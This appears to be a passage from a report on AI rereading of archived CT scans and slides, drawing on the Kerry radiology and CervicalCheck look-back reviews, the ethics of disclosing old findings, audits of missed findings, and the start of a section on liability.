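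The distinction is weakest for the aorta. Every patient has an aortic diameter, but a diameter above 3 cm is diagnosed as an aneurysm, which most patients don't have and didn't expect. Rao and colleagues' aorta program differed from the mean of three radiologists' measurements by an average of 1.6 mm, and by 2.2 mm when there was an aneurysm. If it reports 31 mm, the true width may be 29 mm. Small aneurysms usually call for repeat scans, so a 2 mm error could start years of monitoring. Even when the measurement is right, the patient may live with worry about an aneurysm that never grows enough to need surgery. A radiologist who remeasures the aorta before anyone contacts the patient can catch a measurement error, but can't prevent the worry caused by a correct diagnosis.

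Measuring a known risk marker is therefore safest when the confirming test is harmless and a proven treatment exists for people past the threshold. Some of a general model's outputs meet these conditions and many don't, so a hospital has to decide for each finding whether to report it.

### What open release changes

Anyone can download RADAR's code and trained weights, the numbers it learned in training. Percival's code is also public. According to NIH's *Machine learning analysis of CT scans*, Stanford researchers released another general CT model, Merlin, with its code and dataset while they were still hoping for approval for clinical use. RADAR's makers have used the Merlin data to train a second version of their model.

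Open release makes it easier to check a developer's claims. Rao and colleagues point out that sellers of commercial software keep their code and much of their test data private, so hospitals can't fully judge how the software will perform on their own patients. With an open model, a hospital can run a sample of its scans and count the findings the model flags before spending any money. Outside researchers can do the same and publish the false flags for each condition.

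It also removes some of the delays that used to force a hospital to plan. A hospital that buys software has to negotiate a contract, and somebody will probably ask who is going to read the results. A research group that already has permission to use an archive could download RADAR and run all 146 checks without anyone asking that. Running them on 100,000 scans of healthy people, at 99% specificity for each check, would produce about 146,000 false flags. A radiologist who spent two minutes on each would need almost 4,900 hours to review them.

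An open model also does not come with approval for use in patient care. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared the bone and aorta programs in *Comp2Comp*, but Rao and colleagues stress that the open platform has no clearance. The cleared versions went through the quality system of the company Bunkerhill Health.

RADAR's release page has shown only 35 downloads in a month, so few groups may be using it so far, but one download is enough to search a whole archive. A group that only wants to count flags can remove the patients' names first. But if it keeps no way to restore them and a radiologist later sees an untreated aneurysm on one of the scans, nobody can warn the patient.

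## Two Irish look-back reviews: recalling patients and disclosing errors

When AI flags an untreated disease on an old scan, the hospital has to find the patient, arrange tests and explain why nobody mentioned the disease earlier. Two Irish health services have carried out large look-back reviews, rereading old scans or slides without AI. In 2017 and 2018, University Hospital Kerry had radiologists reread 46,234 stored scans, about one month to two years old. CervicalCheck, the national cervical screening programme, had laboratories reread old smear slides from women who had since developed cervical cancer.

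### Why Kerry reread its scans

In July and August 2017, managers at the Kerry hospital learned of three serious diagnostic errors by one locum (temporary) radiologist. RTÉ's *University Hospital Kerry reviewing over 46,000 scans* reports that the hospital first checked a sample of the radiologist's work. In late August the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service, approved a full review. It eventually covered CT scans, ultrasounds and X-rays taken of 26,754 patients between March 2016 and July 2017.

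Doctors had already questioned the quality of some of the radiologist's reports, and others had worried about the workload. The radiologist was reading more than 3,000 scans a month, while a consultant rarely reads more than 12,500 to 15,000 a year, according to The Irish Times' *How problems addressed remains key to progress in health*. Gerard O'Callaghan, who chaired the review, said the hospital's other radiologists had similar workloads.

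The review's stated purpose was to find harmed patients and care for them. The Irish Times' *Kerry scans review finds 11 cancer patients had a delayed diagnosis* reports that the review did not test whether the radiologist made more errors than normal, and that it left any question of blame to the Medical Council, which regulates doctors.

### From rereading to recall

Six outside radiologists worked on the review at first, and WLR FM's *Four patients in Kerry scan review need treatment* later reported that up to a dozen consultants were involved. They gave each scan a score:

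- Score 1 meant that they agreed with the original report or saw only a minor abnormality of no lasting importance.
- Score 2 meant an unreported finding that was unlikely to matter but might call for a new scan.
- Score 3 meant an unreported finding of possible or definite concern, which the reader had to pass on immediately.

A group of doctors then compared 1,789 reports with the patients' other records to see whether each patient had received the right care at the time and whether a new scan was needed. The counts in this table come from The Journal's *11 patients had their cancer diagnosis delayed and four have since died* and RTÉ's *Kerry scans review finds 11 cancer diagnoses were delayed*.

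| Kerry look-back review | Number |
|---|---|
| Scans reread | 46,234 |
| Score 1 | 44,831 |
| Score 2 | 1,298 |
| Score 3 | 105 |
| Reports checked against other records | 1,789 |
| Patients selected for recall | 422 |
| Patients who needed follow-up after a new scan | 59 |
| Delayed cancer diagnoses first found by the rereading | 3 |

Checking the records spared many patients a recall. The HSE's *University Hospital Kerry Radiology Look-Back Review Report* (2018), quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Review finds University Hospital Kerry delayed cancer diagnoses in 11 patients*, says most patients came to no direct harm "due to the diligence of their treating Doctors". For example, if a radiology report missed a shadow on the lung, a doctor worried by the patient's cough might have ordered a CT scan anyway.

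The hospital contacted patients through their GPs, opened a telephone helpline and appointed a coordinator to arrange follow-up care. It promised to call urgent cases before the review was finished, and it later wrote to all patients with their results. It could not reach nine of the 422, because they had been visiting or living temporarily in Kerry and had left contact details that no longer worked. The reviewers judged all nine to be at low risk.

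Recalls lagged well behind the rereading. By December 2017, the radiologists had reread nearly 18,000 scans and the hospital had recalled 21 patients. It had recalled 72 when the review was 73% complete and 272 when the rereading finished in February 2018, according to RTÉ's *Review of over 46,200 scans at Kerry University Hospital complete*. It eventually recalled 422. A hospital that planned its clinics around the early numbers would have reserved far too few appointments.

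### Three cancers for 422 recalls

The review identified 11 patients whose delayed cancer diagnosis had seriously affected their health. Six had lung cancer. The delays ranged from two days to 76 weeks, and four of the patients had died before the report came out. Claire O'Brien, the hospital's clinical director, said there was a "strong likelihood" that the four had died prematurely, according to The Irish Times' *Scan reading errors at Kerry hospital linked to four premature deaths*.

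The rereading uncovered only three of the 11. Three others had prompted the review, and the remaining five were found when patients returned to the hospital or in separate reviews. The hospital therefore selected about 140 patients for recall for each cancer that the rereading found first. In Ningbo, about one in 12 of the patients selected for follow-up had pancreatic cancer. But the Kerry readers were looking for any missed disease, and some of the 59 patients who needed follow-up may have benefited from treatment for something other than cancer.

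Some of the new scans also revealed unrelated diseases that the old scans did not show, even in hindsight. The hospital had recalled these patients to correct an error and then had incidental findings to follow up as well. The report's summary doesn't include the number of these findings or whether the patients benefited.

Press accounts of the review don't give its cost. A consultant normally reads 12,500 to 15,000 scans a year, so the review's 46,234 scans amount to between three and four years of one consultant's reading, not counting the record checks, phone calls and repeat scans.

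The repeat scans also needed machines and staff that other patients were waiting for. SIPTU, which represents the hospital's radiographers, said the review was putting huge pressure on an already short-staffed unit. It also said managers had not briefed the radiographers on what to tell recalled patients, some of whom arrived upset. Nobody has published figures on how long other patients waited as a result.

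### The CervicalCheck audit

In a smear test, a doctor or nurse collects cells from the cervix, and laboratory staff examine them under a microscope for changes that could turn into cancer. CervicalCheck began offering free smear tests in 2008. When its staff learned that a woman had developed cervical cancer, they looked at her screening history and decided whether anything in it needed further review.

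*Scoping Inquiry into the CervicalCheck Screening Programme* (Scally, 2018) describes how this audit worked. By March 2015, CervicalCheck knew of 1,067 cervical cancers. Its staff chose 300 for review, and 234 of those required slides to be reread. The laboratory that had first read the slide read it again. If it saw a high-grade abnormality, the kind most likely to become cancer, the review ended there. If it confirmed its original result, a second laboratory read the slide, and if the two disagreed about a high-grade abnormality, a third reading was final. The audit therefore accepted a high-grade result from the first rereading without a check, but had another reader look for abnormalities when the first rereading was normal.

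Results were available for 190 of the 234 cases. In 120 of these, the new reading would have led to a referral for colposcopy, a closer examination of the cervix. CervicalCheck considered that the original result could have affected the woman's care in only 62 of the 120, because the other women had their smears within 18 months of diagnosis. Scally rejected this cut-off as "undoubtedly flawed", since a tumour can grow considerably in 18 months.

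### How the women came to be told

CervicalCheck had set up the audit mainly to help laboratories learn from their errors. It didn't write down an aim for the audit until the fifth version of its instructions, in February 2016, around the time it began sending letters disclosing the results. The letters went to the women's doctors, and no rule required the doctors to tell the women.

Vicky Phelan, who died in 2022, had a smear in 2011 that an American laboratory reported as normal. In 2014 doctors diagnosed her with cervical cancer. The audit concluded that the 2011 result was wrong, but she did not learn this until 2017. She sued the laboratory, which settled for €2.5 million without admitting liability, and she refused a confidentiality agreement. After her case became public in April 2018, the HSE confirmed that the audit had changed the results of 206 women with cancer, most of whom had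 not been told. The Journal later put the number at 221 or more.

The government asked Gabriel Scally, a public health doctor, to investigate. More than 150 women and relatives contacted his inquiry. Many were angry that nobody had told them when the results first came in, and equally angry about how hurriedly they were eventually told. Scally wrote that the way they were told ranged from unsatisfactory to "damaging, hurtful and offensive". Women also struggled to get copies of their medical records, which led some to suspect a cover-up.

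Scally blamed a failure of the whole system. He was satisfied with quality management at the laboratories then in use, but found the audit poorly planned, with no clear instructions to laboratories on how to reread a slide. He recommended continuing to audit screening, with at least two patient advocates helping to oversee the work.

### What the expert panel found

The government also commissioned an independent rereading, led by Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The panel reread 1,659 slides from 1,038 women, 1,034 of whom had developed cancer, and compared its results with CervicalCheck's. According to The Journal's *Can Ireland win women's full trust in CervicalCheck back?*, the panel reached a different result for 308 women (30%) and considered that CervicalCheck's result had made the outcome worse for 159 (15%). The Irish Times' *CervicalCheck review* reports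 that 12 of the 159 women had died.

The disagreement looks larger among only the slides that CervicalCheck had originally read as negative. The panel confirmed 55.1% of these as negative but read almost 15% as low-grade and 30% as high-grade, according to a statement recorded by the Oireachtas (2019), Ireland's parliament. In a much larger English audit, also of women with cervical cancer, reviewers confirmed 51% of the original negatives.

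The panel's sample was enriched, like that of the Massachusetts mammogram study, because it covered about 1,000 women with cancer out of more than a million women screened. Neither 30% nor 45% is therefore the share of all Irish smears that laboratories misread. The English result suggests that laboratories reading for CervicalCheck were no worse than those in a comparable programme. That is no comfort to the 159 women, and both audits could have overstated the errors in the same way, because readers in both were examining slides from women with cancer.

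### Hindsight bias

Knowing that cancer followed makes an abnormality easier to see on an earlier slide, as it does on an old mammogram. This hindsight bias can affect even a careful and honest reader. Many slides contain a few odd-looking cells that could be early disease or could be harmless, and it is reasonable to take them more seriously when disease is more likely. In terms of probability,

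$$\text{odds after seeing the cells} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

where the likelihood ratio is how much more common such cells are in women with precancerous changes than in women without them. Scally cites a review in which about 20 of every 1,000 women screened had precancerous changes. Suppose that the odd-looking cells are five times as common in these women, and that an audit reader expects half the slides to be abnormal.

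| | Routine screening | Audit after cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disease before looking | 2% | 50% (assumed) |
| Odds before looking | 1 to 49 | 1 to 1 |
| Odds after seeing the cells | 5 to 49 | 5 to 1 |
| Chance of disease after looking | 9% | 83% |

The two readers see the same cells and reason in the same way, but one might call the slide normal and the other abnormal. The audit reader may also look for longer. One Irish laboratory told Scally's team that it tried to reproduce routine conditions while also going over the slides with a "fine tooth comb", which are hard to do together.

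The Kerry radiologists had a milder form of the problem. Few of the thousands of patients whose scans they reread had a known missed cancer, but the radiologists knew that the hospital had doubts about the original reader. The HSE acknowledged in its report that this knowledge could have influenced their readings.

### Blinded rereading and its limits

The usual remedy is to hide the outcome from the reader. The organisers mix the slides in question with ordinary ones, remove the original results and ask several readers to work at their normal pace. If most of them pass a slide as normal, its first reader probably did nothing unusual. In Kerry, mixing the locum's scans with those of other radiologists could also have shown whether the locum made more errors than they did. In the review, 3% of the scans scored 2 or 3, and The Journal (2018) cites an estimate that radiologists make errors in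 3–5% of their daily work. But the two figures may cover different kinds of error, so comparing them can't show whether the locum was unusually inaccurate.

Keeping readers fully blinded is hard. The Coombe hospital in Dublin slipped audit slides into its routine work, but acknowledged that staff might notice the out-of-sequence slide numbers, and readers who suspect a test will look harder. The proportion of abnormal slides matters too. To hide the expert panel's 1,659 slides at a rate of one in 50, the organisers would have needed about 81,000 other slides.

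Blinding is also the wrong method for deciding what care a patient needs now. If an old scan may show a tumour, the radiologist should read it alongside the later scans, symptoms and blood results. A hospital may therefore need two readings of the same scan, an informed one for the patient's care and a blinded one to judge the original reader.

### Why a disagreement is not proof of negligence

The second reader can be wrong. In September 2017, pathologists from the laboratories and the outside reviewers discussed 24 of CervicalCheck's audited cases. The group disagreed with the audit's final diagnosis in 11 cases and could not agree on a diagnosis in another, so it confirmed only half of the audit's diagnoses. The cases were not a random sample, so the audit as a whole may have been more reliable than this suggests.

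A competent first reader may have missed an abnormality that the second reader correctly identifies. In the review that Scally cites, a single smear test missed five of every 20 women with precancerous changes. Screening programmes repeat the test every few years partly for this reason. Some programmes sort missed abnormalities into those that most readers would have detected and those that most would not, but Scally notes that experts often have to debate which group a slide belongs in.

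A court must also decide whether the reader fell below the standard of care, a question the Irish courts considered in the Morrissey case, and whether the error harmed the patient. The expert panel did not assess negligence. It disagreed with the original result for 308 women but concluded that this result had worsened the outcome for only about half of them.

### The cost to public trust

In May 2018 the health minister offered a free repeat smear to any woman who had already had one through CervicalCheck. The offer was meant to reassure women, but it overloaded the laboratories. For *Trust and cancer screening* (2021), O'Donovan, Mooney and colleagues interviewed 48 women from the screening register in 2019. Some described long waits for an appointment and then for a result, and some had worried for weeks or months before learning that nothing was wrong.

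All 48 women interviewed brought up the scandal without prompting, and many had lost confidence in their past and future results. Most who had attended regularly still intended to go for screening. Most who had missed tests said they were more aware of screening but did not plan to attend more often. The interviews can't show how many Irish women stopped attending, because the sample was small and women with strong views may have been more willing to take part.

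Poor wording can add to the alarm. An Irish Times article on Kerry described "serious errors" in the reading of almost 1,300 scans, although the reviewers had scored nearly all of those findings as unlikely to matter. A hospital that publishes the results of a reread should explain what each category means and how many patients were harmed.

### The 2023 disclosure law

Ireland has since made disclosure compulsory in some cases. The Patient Safety (Notifiable Incidents and Open Disclosure) Act 2023 requires health services to tell the patient or family about any of 13 listed kinds of serious incident, and to notify the relevant authority. All but one section of the Act came into force on 26 September 2024, according to the Irish Statute Book's *Patient Safety (Notifiable Incidents and Open Disclosure) Act 2023 (Commencement) Order 2024* (2024).

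Part 5 of the Act sets out a separate procedure for cancer screening, summarised in *Patient Safety Act commences introducing mandatory open disclosure* by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The screening service must tell patients that they have a right to ask for a review of their screening results. After the review, the service meets the patient to discuss the findings. Martin (2024), a lawyer, writes that a provider can be fined up to €5,000 if it fails to hold a required meeting without a valid reason.

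Under this procedure, the patient decides whether anyone rereads her slides, and she knows that a result is coming. The women in the original audit had no such choice. But Part 5 covers only screening services, so it would not apply to a hospital that ran AI over its ordinary CT scans. The rest of the Act would require the hospital to disclose a missed tumour only if the case matched one of the 13 listed incidents, though the hospital might still have an ethical duty to tell the patient in other cases.

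### What AI would change

AI could have done most of the first reading in Kerry, saving several years of a consultant's time. Staff would still have had to check records, phone patients and repeat scans, and AI could easily have added to that work. A general model running 146 checks on each of 46,234 scans of healthy people, with 99% specificity on each check, would raise about 67,500 false flags. That is 48 times the 1,403 scans that the Kerry radiologists scored 2 or 3.

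Kerry also had grounds to doubt one radiologist, whereas a hospital that rereads its whole archive with AI has no particular reason to doubt the original reports. CervicalCheck's audit covered women who already knew they had cancer, so its results could explain what had happened but could not lead to an earlier diagnosis. An AI reread looks for people who don't yet know they are ill. If a hospital took two years to decide who should tell them, a delay that some of the Irish women experienced, these patients could lose their chance of treatment.

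AI can reduce hindsight bias, because software given only the old scan applies the same threshold to every patient, whether or not disease followed. But a radiologist who checks a flagged scan knows that the software found something suspicious. Mixing in some unflagged scans would help show how much this knowledge affects the radiologist's judgement. A flag is also poor evidence against the original radiologist, since software may detect a pattern that no competent person would have noticed.

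Patients will usually be harder to find from an older archive than in Kerry, where the hospital lost touch with only nine of 422 within about two years. The Kerry reviewers also had a national system for storing and sharing images, which they called "hugely beneficial" in their report. A hospital whose old scans are spread over several systems would first have to bring them together.

Hospitals that send scans to outside companies also need to agree with them in advance on what the hospitals may disclose. Quest Diagnostics, an American company that read many of CervicalCheck's slides, strongly opposed releasing the audit's results, and its lawyers corresponded at length with the HSE's. An AI supplier might object similarly if a reread exposed errors by its earlier software, so the contract should allow the hospital to tell patients about them.

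## Emory University's question: when must patients be told about old findings?

University Hospital Kerry reread its scans to find patients who needed care, so it planned from the start to contact them. A team that runs AI over stored scans to test the software or audit its radiologists may have no such plan. Radiologists and AI specialists at Emory University in Atlanta discussed what such a team should do if the software finds dozens of lung nodules on scans from years ago. The question was whether the team could assume that other doctors had since dealt with the nodules or had to contact every patient. Nabile Safdar and two co-authors described the discussion in the ACR Bulletin in March 2023.

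### What the Emory group agreed

Most of the group thought that AI changes little in current care. If software flags something unexpected on a new scan, a physician should review it and pass it on where necessary, just as a radiologist would without AI. The group took a different view of large collections of old scans that a hospital rereads for research, administration or quality improvement. There it may be impracticable to check every flag against the patient's record and report every finding. Safdar and the others list the factors to weigh:

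- the accuracy of the AI and the disease it looks for
- the number of scans and the staff available to review the flags
- any conditions from the research ethics board
- the age of the scans, and whether the patients are still easy to reach

They add that such projects often use software that regulators haven't cleared or that is still in development.

They don't rank these factors, so two departments could use the same list and reach opposite decisions about a probable aneurysm on a scan from eight years ago. But they suggest that each department consider a written policy, and Emory's group held its discussions before applying AI. A team that waits until the AI has flagged scans will already know how many phone calls each policy would require, and it may choose the policy that requires the fewest.

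### Looking again and telling

A hospital might have a duty to reread patients' old scans, or only a duty to tell them about anything that someone happens to see. *Incidental findings in population imaging revisited* reports wide support for a duty to disclose a relevant finding if a researcher detects it. But researchers have control over what gets detected, because they decide who reviews the scans and what training the reviewers have. A hospital using AI has even more control, since it also chooses the software and the threshold for flagging a scan.

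Koplin, Savulescu and Vears (2020), in *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings*, argued that researchers who sequence a person's genes to study one disease sometimes have a duty to check for others. If a result is important enough to disclose when a researcher finds it by chance, they reasoned, it is important enough to look for, provided the institution can afford the search. They conceded that searching probably still cost too much in 2020, but expected the duty to arise as costs fell.

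AI has made one part of the search cheap. Suppose that software produces $n$ flags, that each costs $c$ to check, and that radiologists confirm $k$ of them. Telling a patient costs $r$. Follow-up brings a benefit $B$ with probability $p$, and otherwise does harm $H$. Telling is worthwhile if

$$pB - (1-p)H > r$$

and looking is worthwhile if

$$k\,[\,pB - (1-p)H - r\,] > nc$$

Nobody can measure all of these on one scale, but the inequalities show that a hospital can have a duty to tell patients about findings without having a duty to look for them. If telling patients would do more harm than good, so would looking. If telling is worthwhile, looking may still not be, because someone has to check all $n$ flags. But once a radiologist has confirmed a finding, that work is done and is no longer a reason not to tell the patient.

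### Is it an easy rescue?

Cyphers and colleagues derive a duty from Singer's shallow pond that depends on the search being easy, and they have good evidence that software can easily search reports. At Northwestern University, a program that reads new reports flagged 5.15% of all imaging, or 68 examinations a day, as needing follow-up for a lung finding. Its sensitivity was 77.1% and its specificity 99.5%, which imply that about nine in ten flags were correct.

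The work after the search would be much harder. At 68 a day, one year of reports would yield about 25,000 flags. Cyphers and colleagues expect that doctors have already followed up most old findings. But in the study of lung nodules that used AI as a safety net, 30% of the significant nodules had not had appropriate follow-up. If 30% of these flags also lacked it, the hospital would have to contact about 7,500 patients. Duke University's programme for unexpected findings had three specially trained staff, according to RSNA. At that programme's rates, 7,500 patients would occupy about six staff for a year and need more than 4,000 follow-up scans. Rereading images would add the work of checking every flag.

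Nix (2026), in *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies*, rejects easy rescue as a reason for researchers to look for incidental findings at all. Nix argues that a rescue is easy only if it is virtually certain to demand little of the rescuer, place little burden on the person being rescued, and help them. Incidental findings rarely meet this standard. For example, a colloid cyst in the brain can block the flow of fluid and require surgery, but in one study 93 of 98 patients with symptomless cysts had not needed an operation after ten years. For some tangles of abnormal blood vessels, doctors don't know whether to operate or wait.

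Nix misreads some of the evidence. The article presents UK Biobank's results from 1,000 volunteers as brain findings, although the scans also covered the heart and body. It also gives the radiologists' specificity as 19%, but they raised 158 false alarms among 979 people without serious disease, a specificity of about 84%. Nix's argument still holds, because few of the people who received letters turned out to have serious disease.

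Koplin and colleagues use a looser test, in which the expected benefit must be large compared with the burden of helping, and that burden must be bearable. By their standard, we ought to call an ambulance for the victim of a hit-and-run even though the paramedics may fail. This test suits medicine better than Nix's near-certainty, which few treatments could meet. But it also requires a hospital to estimate benefits and harms for each kind of finding, and the pond comparison doesn't provide those estimates. The comparison is most convincing for a large untreated aneurysm that a radiologist has confirmed in a patient who is well enough for surgery and can still be contacted.

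### Researchers and hospitals

Most of this debate concerns research volunteers, to whom researchers may owe less than a doctor owes a patient. A US presidential commission concluded that researchers need not look for findings outside the aims of their study. *A Systematic Review of the Management of Incidental Findings in Genomic Research* sets out the case against returning even the findings researchers come across. Research aims to produce general knowledge, and participants who receive results may mistake research for treatment. Returning findings also costs money and may mean re-identifying people whose names researchers had removed from the data.

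Other scholars defend a duty to disclose, and Nix summarises their reasons. They argue that researchers have a professional relationship with participants, who entrust them with part of their health. *A Just Standard* (Graham, Hallowell and Savulescu, 2021) appeals to justice, arguing that publicly funded researchers act for the state and owe people basic care.

All three reasons apply more strongly to a hospital that rereads its own patients' scans. The patients came for care, the hospital may still be treating them, and it still has duties to them even if a research team ran the software. However, the duty to read a scan competently once doesn't require a hospital to reread it whenever better software appears. Otherwise, the hospital would have to search its whole archive again after every update.

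### How geneticists handle reinterpreted results

Geneticists have argued about a similar problem since at least 1999. A laboratory may report a gene variant as of uncertain significance and learn years later that it causes disease. *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation* (Sentell and Zawati, 2025) cites a study of hereditary cancer tests in which 7% of patients had a variant reclassified. About 12% of those changes, affecting less than 1% of all patients tested, could significantly alter care.

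The European Society of Human Genetics holds that laboratories have no responsibility to reanalyse old data systematically, but that a laboratory that does change a variant's classification must update its reports and contact the clinicians of patients who may be affected. The society considers recontacting patients desirable when the new information is useful to them, provided that the health service can sustain the work (Carrieri, Howard and colleagues, 2018, *Recontacting patients in clinical genetics services*).

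Not everyone accepts this division. Some ethicists think that ordering a genetic test creates a continuing duty to reinterpret its results, whatever the practical obstacles. Others think universal reinterpretation is impractical and that laboratories should mostly wait for a clinician to ask. In one survey, 59% of clinicians but 39% of laboratory directors thought laboratories should initiate reinterpretation. Radiologists and referring doctors could easily disagree in the same way about who should act on an old scan.

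The European rule would work for archives too. A hospital would not have to reread every old scan, but a radiologist who confirmed a missed aneurysm would have to correct the report and tell the patient's doctor. The comparison is limited, though, because a gene variant lasts for life and may matter to relatives, while a nodule from 2017 may have vanished. Reclassifying a variant also often brings relief, whereas an AI search for missed disease brings mostly bad news. In a study of more than 1.9 million hereditary cancer tests, only about a fifth of reclassifications were upgrades to a harmful or probably harmful variant. An AI search may also reveal a mistake, whereas a geneticist can usually explain that the science has changed. The Irish women's anger suggests how much harder it can be to tell patients about a mistake.

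Radiologists have more guidance on what to do about an incidental finding than on whether to search for old ones. ACR's *Incidental Findings* gives step-by-step recommendations for managing incidental findings and warns of over-testing where such guidance is lacking. The ACR and the American College of Emergency Physicians also announced recommendations on reporting and communicating findings from emergency department scans (ACR, 2023). A hospital could use this guidance to decide which nodules need another scan, but it would have to allow for the years that have passed since the original scan.

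### The right not to know

Some people would rather not hear about a disease that may never trouble them. Carrieri and colleagues point out that a call from a former clinic can intrude on someone's privacy, revive memories of a painful time and affect their insurance. *Anticipating Moral and Economic Considerations, Opportunities, and Potential Frictions for AI* (Schilder, Keyser and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Dutch workshop of 17 people, including radiologists, patient representatives and industry staff. Participants expected AI to produce more incidental findings and wanted doctors to talk with patients before a scan about the right not to know.

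For archived scans, that moment has passed. Asking patients now whether they want to know about a finding tells them there is one. Few earlier consent forms will resolve this. Even in genetic sequencing, where doctors expect results to change, only 23 of 58 forms in one study mentioned contacting the patient again for clinical reasons.

Patients who were never asked whether they want to hear about old findings have not refused, so their silence is a weak reason to withhold a serious and treatable finding, though a better reason to withhold one that no treatment would change. For future scans, a hospital could ask in the appointment letter whether the patient wants to be told about anything found later.

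### An NHS trust that could have told its patients

An English hospital trust used appointment letters in a similar way, but to ask patients about taking part in research. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* (Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues, 2023) describes a study at Sandwell and West Birmingham NHS Trust from December 2020 to March 2022. Patients due for a chest X-ray or CT scan could opt out by returning a slip, and 394 did. The study included scans from the previous three years as well as new ones, so only part of it involved rereading archived scans.

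Software from IBM Watson Health Imaging, which sponsored the study, compared each image with the radiologist's report and flagged anything the report seemed to leave out. Two senior radiologists then checked the flags without knowing the patient's name, age or sex, and a third settled disagreements.

| Finding | Scans processed | Flags | Confirmed as missed | Share of scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
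| Emphysema (CT) | 3,142 | 63 | 29 | 0.92% |
| Widened aorta (CT) | 3,142 | 37 | 16 | 0.51% |
| Lung nodule (CT) | 3,142 | 109 | 10 | 0.32% |
| Lung clot (CT) | 2,131 | 52 | 6 | 0.28% |
| Rib fracture (X-ray) | 9,864 | 36 | 2 | 0.02% |
| Collapsed lung (X-ray) | 9,657 | 33 | 0 | 0% |

The researchers had removed names from the scans, but the trust could still have told patients because the lead clinical scientist kept a key linking each scan to its patient. If the two radiologists confirmed a significant missed finding, the trust would use the key to notify the patient's clinical team. Bhatia and colleagues report no clinically significant missed findings and don't describe telling any patient. They did refer minor findings for cardiology review, presumably using the key.

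They don't explain why none of the six missed clots or ten missed nodules was significant. Some of the clots may have been very small. But a nodule's importance depends on the patient, and a small one matters more in a smoker. A hospital that keeps a key should therefore use it to identify the patient before judging whether a finding matters.

Bhatia and colleagues also conclude that their radiologists missed far less than the 3–5% of findings expected from earlier research. But that figure covers errors of all kinds, and they compare it with the rate for one condition at a time. The software was also set to detect only 50% of nodules and emphysema, 60% of clots and 65% of widened aortas. If it detected missed findings at those rates, the true number of missed findings on CT would be about 113 instead of 61, or 3.6 per 100 CT scans from these four conditions alone.

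### Other audits of missed findings

Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, tested similar software on chest X-rays from 2018 at a Dutch cancer centre and from 2021–2022 at a general hospital. A radiologist employed by the software company dismissed all but 47 of the 5,289 flags, spending about three seconds on each. Radiologists at the two hospitals then confirmed 35 of the 47. They rejected the other 12 because the abnormality wasn't clearly there (seven), was already known and hadn't changed (three) or didn't matter (two). One of the 35 was a lung spot in a woman with ovarian cancer. A CT scan confirmed the spot, and doctors diagnosed it as a metastasis.

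In *Identifying radiologically significant incidental breast lesions on chest CT* (2025), Thomas, Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues reread scans from June 2017 that radiologists at a teleradiology practice had first read remotely. The new readers confirmed 76 breast lesions that looked significant. The original radiologists had reported 30 of them.

| | NHS trust | Dutch hospitals | US teleradiology practice |
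|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 13,006 | 25,104 | 3,541 |
| Flagged for review | 330 | 5,289 | 262 |
| Missed findings confirmed | 63 | 35 | 46 |
| Missed findings per 1,000 scans | 4.8 | 1.4 | 13.0 |
| Reviews per missed finding | 5 | 151 | 6 |

These rates can't be used to rank the radiologists, because the audits looked for different things on different kinds of scan. In the Dutch audit, nobody rechecked the flags that the company's radiologist had dismissed, so some of those may have been real missed findings. The problem of telling patients is most acute in the American audit. A remote practice would usually have to contact patients through the hospital that ordered the scan, and by 2025 most of the dangerous cancers among the 46 lesions would already have been discovered.

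### Should rejected flags go in the record?

The Emory group could not agree on whether to store AI results that a radiologist has rejected, or whether to show them to patients. The Norwegian mammograms suggest that some rejected results are correct, and a stored result might prompt a later doctor to look again.

But there are many rejected flags, and most are wrong. If the Dutch hospitals had stored theirs, about one chest X-ray in five would carry a warning that a radiologist had already dismissed. In the United States, patients can generally read their reports on an online portal, so a stored flag could cause the same worry as a letter. As an older precedent, Safdar and the others mention that breast radiologists, who have long used software that marks suspicious spots, leave the marks they dismiss out of their reports.

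A hospital could leave rejected flags out of the patient's record and keep them, with the reason for each rejection, in a separate log for checking the software. If the software proved right more often than expected, the hospital could then find the patients again. The log might also matter in a lawsuit, so the hospital should take legal advice before setting it up.

### When no letter comes

If a hospital announces that AI has reread its archive, patients and their doctors may assume that hearing nothing means the scans are normal. UK Biobank faced the same risk. An unflagged scan should reassure them less the more the software misses.

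*Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* tested a program on 5,722 chest X-rays that British GPs had requested. The program flagged 60.9% of the patients who had cancer. A patient's chance of cancer was 1.6% before the program read the X-ray and 0.8% if it raised no flag. An unflagged X-ray is somewhat reassuring, but a patient with a persistent cough still needs to see a doctor.

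A study of lung clots at Emory's own hospitals provides a more direct warning. Mansuri and colleagues looked at 1,225 patients who had a routine CT scan and then, within 30 days, a dedicated scan for clots. Radiologists had reported a definite or possible clot on 91 of the routine scans, and the dedicated scans confirmed 61 of them. The AI had missed 19 of those 61.

| Radiologist reported a definite or possible clot | Patients | Clot confirmed |
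|---|---|---|
| AI also flagged the scan | 54 | 42 (78%) |
| AI did not flag it | 37 | 19 (51%) |

When the radiologist suspected a clot and the AI did not, the radiologist was right about half the time. A doctor who trusted the AI in those cases would have left 19 people with clots untreated. A radiologist had already suspected all 19 clots, so finding them did not depend on the AI. An archive reread has no such backup, because it looks for clots that the radiologist did not report.

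These patients were not typical, because doctors had a reason to order the second scan. In another study that Mansuri and colleagues cite, AI raised radiologists' sensitivity for unsuspected clots from 80.0% to 96.2%. But that gain came from adding the AI's flags to the radiologists' own readings, so it is no reason to treat an unflagged scan as clear. A hospital that announces a reread should therefore name the diseases the software looked for, say roughly how many cases it misses, and tell patients with symptoms to see a doctor whether or not they receive a letter.

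## Mock trials and the law: who is liable for a finding on an old scan

When a hospital rereads its archive and finds a tumour that a radiologist missed, the patient may sue the radiologist, the hospital or the company that sold the software. No court appears to have decided a case about AI rereading of stored scans. The best evidence on how jurors might react comes from two experiments with invented lawsuits, and the closest legal precedents concern diagnoses that people missed without AI.

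### When jurors hear that the AI was right

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, ran both experiments with colleagues. The university's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first, which appeared in NEJM AI. In that experiment, 652 members of the public judged a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and 682 judged one who had missed a cancer in a patient who later died.

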